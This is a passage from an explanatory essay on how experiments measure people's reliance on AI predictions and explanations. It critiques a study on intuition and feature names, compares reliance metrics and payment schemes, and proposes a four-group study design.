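We also can't tell which belief was responsible, because items G and H conflict with both. This is unavoidable when the two features point in opposite directions. Adding profiles in which they point the same way would help. For example, a prediction of high income for a 48-year-old with a master's degree fits M whichever feature is highlighted, so R would have to be the cause of any lower agreement when the explanation highlights age. Chen and colleagues left out such profiles, reasoning that relevance doesn't matter for them.

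### What happened when the names were hidden

The other 106 participants saw "feature A" and "feature B" instead of education and age, and the real values were replaced with numbers between 0 and 1, so a master's degree became 0.85 and an age of 24 became 0.10. Chen and colleagues predicted that people without intuition would agree with the AI more often. They report 70.64% agreement in this group, compared with 54.32% among all 136 participants who saw the names.

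The paper's appendix gives different figures for the anonymised group. Agreement on the eight items ranges from 39.31% to 48.70% and averages about 45%. If these figures are correct, the overall rate cannot be 70.64%, and the anonymised group agreed less than the named group, not more. The appendix's figures for the named group match the text. The main result about removing intuition is therefore unreliable until somebody resolves the mismatch.

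Even if 70.64% is correct, the comparison depends on the choice of items. Half of the predictions were designed to contradict common belief, which lowered agreement in the named group. Among participants who held both beliefs, agreement averaged 87% on the items whose predictions fit those beliefs and 24% on the rest. If three quarters of the predictions had fit, their overall agreement would have been about 71%, almost the same as the anonymised group's 70.64%. A real model trained on incomes would probably agree with common belief at least three quarters of the time, so naming the features could well increase agreement in practice.

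The two groups also read different cover stories. The named group read that each profile contained two facts about a person, while the anonymised group read that a neural network had combined education, age "and many other factors" into two features. The anonymised group may have followed the AI because they thought its features summarised far more information than they could see. Only the named group answered the questionnaire about beliefs, which may have prompted them to use those beliefs.

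Everyone in both groups saw an explanation, so the comparison can't show that intuition affects how people use explanations. Someone who sees only "feature A: 0.85" has little information to use except the prediction, with or without a highlight.

Finally, the experiment measured how often participants agreed with the model's predictions, not how accurate their guesses were. The researchers invented the profiles, and their list of items gives no true incomes, although the consent form offered an extra cent for each correct guess. Chen and colleagues call their hypothesis about the anonymised group "over-reliance without intuition", but without true incomes there is no way to tell how much reliance is too much. Their proof of Theorem 2 implies that a person with no intuition does best to follow every prediction, and by that standard 70.64% agreement is too low.

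The experiment provides some evidence that people are slightly less likely to accept a prediction when its explanation conflicts with their beliefs. This claim is narrower than Chen and colleagues' theorems, which they say the experiment doesn't directly support.

### Three ways to handle intuition

Stating an assumption about people's beliefs is easy, but the assumption may be wrong. Only 70 of the 136 people in the named group held both R and M, so an analysis that assumed they all did would have been wrong about almost half of the group.

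Measuring beliefs avoids this problem, but the timing of the questions matters. Chen and colleagues asked participants beforehand how education and age relate to income, which of the two was more indicative, and how confident they were about that. Such questions can bring a belief to mind that people wouldn't otherwise have used. Asking afterwards is no better, since the explanations may have changed what people believe. A researcher could ask in a separate session some days earlier, though some participants may not return.

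Hiding the feature names removes most of what people know about the case, along with their ability to judge an explanation. It may still leave some beliefs in place. Someone who sees "feature A: 0.85" may assume that a high number means a high income, and would then find it odd if the model predicted a low income based on feature A.

Researchers could also create the beliefs themselves. They could invent a task, such as sorting imaginary plants, and randomly assign participants to learn different rules before seeing any explanations. Random assignment would support a causal claim about the effect of beliefs, whereas people who already hold different beliefs about income may also differ in education or attention. But a rule learned in five minutes is probably weaker than a belief held for years.

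### Separating trust from learning

An explanation may raise people's accuracy without teaching them when to trust the model, because they may learn about the task directly. For instance, a participant who saw the prediction "fake" may have reread the hotel review and noticed for herself that the writer never names a street.

A task with more than two categories partly separates recognising the model's errors from knowing the right answer. If a model labels a biography "psychologist" and there are five professions to choose from, someone who recognises that the label is wrong still has to pick from the other four. Participants who often reject wrong labels but then choose another wrong profession have learned something about model error without learning the answer. Another method is to show the explanation without the prediction, so that any improvement can't come from trust in the prediction.

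Researchers can also ask for an unaided answer before they show the prediction. This reveals whether the AI changed each person's mind, and in which direction. It has several costs:

- People may stick to an answer once they have given it, which would make the AI look less influential than it is.
- They have to think about every case, which users of a real system may not do.
- A second look at the case may improve their answers without any help from the AI. A group that answers twice without assistance would show by how much.

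Researchers can test the effect of answering first by comparing people who do so with people who see the prediction immediately. Fogliato and colleagues did this with predictions of whether defendants would be re-arrested, and found no clear difference in accuracy. Both groups could still have anchored, one on the prediction and the other on their own first answers, with similar effects on accuracy. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, reanalysed the data and found that the best attainable scores differed between the two groups, so similar accuracy doesn't mean that both used the AI equally well. Researchers can avoid anchoring people on their first answers by collecting unaided answers from a separate group, but they then can't tell whose mind the AI changed.

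Any study that makes a claim about explanations needs a group that sees the prediction without an explanation. In Lai and Tan's study, the group that saw only predictions improved on unaided judgement by about half as much as the heatmap group did. Including such a group requires a larger study, because the difference between two assisted groups is usually smaller than the difference between assisted and unaided people.

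Adding a group that sees random explanations tests whether the content of the explanation matters, but it requires still more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference when accuracy is around 70%, a researcher needs about 330 answers per group. Detecting a 3-point difference, like the one between Lai and Tan's real and random heatmaps, takes about 3,700 per group, and more if answers from the same person tend to be alike. Random highlights can also bias the comparison. If they shade "the" and "of", people may think the model is foolish and reject good predictions, which would make the real explanation look better than it is.

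### Measuring reliance

Once researchers have an initial answer, they still have to decide what counts as relying too much on the AI. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found three competing systems of labels. The table shows how each system labels the same events.

| First answer, AI's answer, final answer | Traditional view | Appropriateness view | Dominance view |
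|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, wrong, wrong | Over-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental reliance |
| Wrong, right, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Right, wrong, right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
| Right, right, wrong | Under-reliance | Not counted | Detrimental under-reliance |

The traditional view leaves out the person's answer before seeing the AI's. The appropriateness view covers only cases in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was right at first. The dominance view is based on whether the AI's influence was good or bad. When someone replaces a wrong answer with the AI's right one, this counts as correct or appropriate under the first two views, but as a beneficial kind of over-reliance under the third. Two studies that both report less over-reliance may therefore have measured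 different things.

The appropriateness view produces two rates, written here in the three-digit notation of Campagner and colleagues:

relative AI reliance = N(011) / (N(011) + N(010))

relative self-reliance = N(101) / (N(101) + N(100))

N is the number of cases with each pattern. The first rate is how often people switch to the AI's answer when they were wrong and it was right. The second is how often they keep their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong. Eight of the studies report the share of answers that agree with the AI, and eight report the share that people change. The two rates together are more informative than either share, because neither share reflects who was right.

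Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed asked for an initial answer. This doesn't show that the practice is common in the field, because they excluded studies that measured only accuracy, agreement or switching.

Scoring each case by who turned out to be right also rewards luck. A person who rejects a prediction that had a 90% chance of being correct gets credit if it happens to be wrong. Guo and colleagues' 2024 framework therefore uses expected scores. It defines the reliance level as the probability that someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from their own:

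γ = P(final answer = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ person's answer)

It then treats following the AI too often or too rarely as a separate error from following it in the wrong cases. In an invented example, people and an AI disagree about 100 hotel reviews, which a careful reader could sort into two kinds.

| Kind of review | Reviews | AI right | AI followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the AI | 50 | 45 | 40 |
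| Favours the person | 50 | 15 | 30 |

Always following the AI gives 60 right answers, and always keeping one's own answer gives 40. An ideal decision-maker would follow the AI on the first kind of review and overrule it on the second, and get 45 + 35 = 80 right, which is 20 more than always following the AI. If the participants don't distinguish between reviews of the same kind, they get 36 + 1 + 9 + 14 = 60 right, the same as always following the AI.

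The participants followed the AI 70 times. An ideal decision-maker who also had to follow it 70 times would do so on all 50 reviews of the first kind and 20 of the second, and would get 72 right. The difference between 80 and 72 is the **reliance loss**, caused by following the AI too often. The difference between 72 and 60 is the **discrimination loss**, caused by following it on the wrong reviews. These losses make up 40% and 60% of the possible improvement. Telling people to be more sceptical addresses only the reliance loss, while a good explanation could address the discrimination loss.

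Guo and colleagues applied this method to an experiment on questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, by Bansal and colleagues, who had suspected that explanations made people over-rely on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did follow the AI too often, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions, called the discrimination loss, and none of the explanations significantly reduced that loss. Guo and colleagues' main benchmark exaggerates the discrimination loss because it treats each question's answer as knowable, but they report reaching the same conclusions with a version that groups cases.

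In Lai and Tan's data, people who were told the classifier's accuracy had a smaller discrimination loss than people who saw the heatmap, and the two groups had similar reliance losses. This is surprising, because the same accuracy figure appeared with every prediction and so couldn't show which ones were wrong. The figure may have helped people decide when their own judgement was strong enough to overrule a classifier that is usually right.

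### What participants need to be told

Any claim that people relied on an AI too much implies that they could have known better. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that a researcher can't make such a claim unless participants had enough information to work out the best decision in principle. Participants need to know:

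- which actions they can take, and which states of the world are possible;
- the payoff for each action in each state;
- how common each state is and how the information they see relates to it, unless the display already gives them the probability of each state.

Their main example is a study in which people decide whether to book a flight that may be delayed. Suppose an AI correctly classifies 80% of delayed flights and 80% of punctual ones, and it predicts that this flight will be delayed. If half of all flights are delayed, this one has an 80% chance of delay. If only 15% are, the chance is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or about 41%. A participant who knows only that the AI is 80% accurate can't tell these situations apart.

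The right choice also depends on the payoffs. If both kinds of mistake are equally costly, booking is best at a 41% risk of delay. In one version of the example, people gain $0.50 for booking a punctual flight and lose $1 for booking a delayed one. If they don't book, they lose $0.50 when the flight is punctual and gain $0.80 when it is delayed. Booking is then best only if the risk is below about 36%, so the right choice at 41% is not to book.

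Hullman and colleagues examined 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions published between 2018 and 2021. Their standard applied to 39 of these, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions. Seven of the 39 gave participants enough information in every condition, three did so in some conditions, and 25 did so in none. The other four reported too little detail to judge. Only seven of the 39 consistently scored participants' answers by the same rule that determined their pay. A researcher who pays a flat fee and then scores accuracy is judging participants by a goal they may not have had.

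The income experiment also gave participants too little information. They knew that about half of the people earned more than $50,000 and that a correct guess paid a cent. They learned that the AI was "not perfect", but not how often it was right, so they could not work out how much to rely on it.

A study that gives participants a table of payoffs may tell us little about real decisions, because nobody gives a doctor such a table. Hullman and colleagues accept that applying laboratory results to the world is "always a leap of faith", but they argue that vague instructions don't bring real goals into the laboratory. A participant choosing an imaginary flight has no meeting to miss, and has to guess what the researchers want. Different guesses produce different answers, and this variation has nothing to do with the real decision.

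Their standard is also narrower than it may seem. If participants knew none of these facts, a randomised experiment can still show that an explanation raised accuracy, but it can't show that people without the explanation decided badly.

The requirement is a more serious problem for research on intuition, because researchers who tell people exactly how education and age relate to income replace the beliefs they wanted to study. Hullman and colleagues suggest treating a person's unaided answer as a separate source of information and judging how well the person chooses between it and the AI's answer, as the 2024 framework does. The researcher then needs to know how accurate people's unaided answers are, but not what they believe.

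For studies that do need beliefs, Hullman and colleagues recommend asking for probabilities and paying by a **proper scoring rule**, under which people expect to earn most by reporting what they really believe. One such rule is

score = 1 − (q − y)²

where q is the reported probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who thinks a delay is 70% likely expects to score 0.79 by reporting 70% and 0.70 by reporting 100%. If the score were 1 − |q − y| instead, they would expect 0.58 for the honest answer and 0.70 for the exaggerated one, so the researcher would collect exaggerated beliefs.

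### Paying people to think

Even people who understand the payoffs may not find it worthwhile to study an explanation. Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju (2026), in *Incentive-Tuning*, reviewed payment in 97 studies, published up to November 2023, in which crowdworkers made decisions with AI. Bonuses appear in 52 studies, and eight don't mention payment. Most researchers gave no reason for the amounts they chose, and only five studies discussed how they had explained the scheme to participants. Kaur and colleagues recommend deciding first which behaviour the payment should encourage, then setting a fair base rate, and only then considering a bonus.

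Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show why low pay can encourage reliance even among perfectly rational people. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer without working on the problem if

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

Here γ is the reward for a correct answer, β is the penalty for a wrong one, and λ is how much avoiding the effort is worth to the person. (This γ is unrelated to the reliance level above.) If a correct answer pays six pence, a wrong one costs nothing, and avoiding the effort is worth a penny, the person will accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. In the income experiment, where a correct guess paid one cent, a person who valued avoiding the effort at half a cent would accept a gap of up to 50 points.

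To test whether bonuses would change this, Holstein and colleagues asked 180 people to identify up to 30 distorted photographs in five minutes. For each photograph, they could accept the AI's label or choose their own. One group earned six pence for every correct answer. Another earned three pence, plus three more if they had chosen the correct answer themselves. The last group earned three pence, plus six more if they had chosen the correct answer themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

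| Payment | AI's label accepted | Accuracy | Own choice matched the AI's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 50.5% | 64.3% | 17.3% |
| Bonus on every photograph | 13.0% | 63.2% | 45.4% |
| Bonus when the AI was unsure | 19.9% | 65.3% | 31.8% |

Both bonuses greatly reduced reliance, but overall accuracy hardly changed. The paper reports the one-point gain from the targeted bonus as highly significant (p < 0.001). With 60 people per group, this effect of 0.09 standard deviations would normally be much too small to detect, so the significance probably depends on how the analysis weighted the data. The targeted bonus looked more useful on photographs where people tend to outperform the AI, with accuracy of 57.3% compared with 49.9% without a bonus.

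Some participants admitted choosing the AI's label themselves just to collect the bonus. The last column may exaggerate how common this was, because people working independently will often reach the same answer as the AI.

The large change in reliance is the most important result for studies of explanations. If a few pence can reduce acceptance of an AI's labels from half to about an eighth, two studies of the same explanation could get different results only because they paid people differently. But the effect of pay isn't consistent. Of the studies Kaur and colleagues reviewed, one found that rewards affected over-reliance, and another found that the amount at stake made no difference to laypeople's trust in a model.

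### A complete design

The following design is the author's proposal, and its numbers are illustrative. It tests the hypothesis that an explanation helps people tell a model's right predictions from its wrong ones only if they can apply beliefs about the task to the explanation.

Researchers train a linear classifier on six features from census records. The records are real so that every case has a true answer. The explanation shows how much each feature raised or lowered the total that determined the prediction.

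Researchers randomly assign participants to one of four groups, which differ in whether the features are named or anonymised and whether participants see an explanation. Everyone sees the prediction and reads the same instructions, except that the anonymised groups also learn that the names are hidden. Those groups see feature values as numbers from 0 to 1, and the researchers reverse some of the scales at random so that a high number doesn't suggest, for example, a high income.

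**Items.** Each person judges 24 cases, drawn at random from a pool of 240. The classifier is right on half of the pool, as in Hase and Bansal's tests, so an explanation can't raise people's accuracy just by making them agree with the classifier more often. The classifier is also right on half of the cases for each label and each level of confidence, because otherwise people with no intuition could beat 50% by rejecting the predictions with the weakest totals.

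The researchers should leave the relationship between strange explanations and errors as it occurs in the data, rather than force half of the explanations to contradict common belief. The study is meant partly to test whether a strange explanation is a sign of an error.

Participants learn that half of the people earn more than $50,000, that half of the predictions are wrong, and that each correct answer pays ten cents. They must pass a short test on these facts before they start.

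A week earlier, the researchers measure the beliefs of people in all four groups. They ask each person to estimate how many out of 100 people with a master's degree earn more than $50,000, and how many out of 100 with only a middle-school education do. They ask similar questions about the other features and pay people for their estimates using a proper scoring rule. The sign of the difference between two estimates gives the person's belief about mechanism, and its size gives their belief about relevance. The researchers check the accuracy of both beliefs against census data.

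**Outcome.** The main result is how much more the explanation raises accuracy with named features than with anonymised ones:

G = (named with explanation − named without) − (anonymised with − anonymised without)

The table shows three possible results, in percentages of correct answers.

| Result | Named, no explanation | Named, explanation | Anonymised, no explanation | Anonymised, explanation | G |
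|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain only with names | 56 | 63 | 50 | 50 | 7 |
| Equal gains | 56 | 61 | 50 | 55 | 0 |
| No gain | 56 | 56 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Equal gains in both conditions would refute the hypothesis, because the explanation would have helped people just as much when they had no beliefs to apply to it. The researchers would first have to rule out that participants had still used their beliefs, for instance because they recognised a feature from its pattern of values. If neither condition showed a gain, the hypothesis could still be true, but the result would be evidence that this explanation doesn't help people with ordinary beliefs about income.

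In the named groups, the explanation should help people whose measured beliefs are accurate more than people whose beliefs are inaccurate. If it doesn't, a positive G may have some other cause, such as people paying more attention to features they recognise. The named groups finish with eight new cases without the AI, to check for learning.

If individual scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the study needs about 180 people per group, or 720 in total, for an 80% chance of detecting a G of 5 points. A simple comparison of two groups would need only 180 people in total to detect a difference that size. The design is also unrealistic, since nobody would use a classifier that is wrong half the time. The study can show whether an explanation's benefit depends on intuition, but estimating the size of that benefit in practice would require a second study with the classifier's normal error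 rate.
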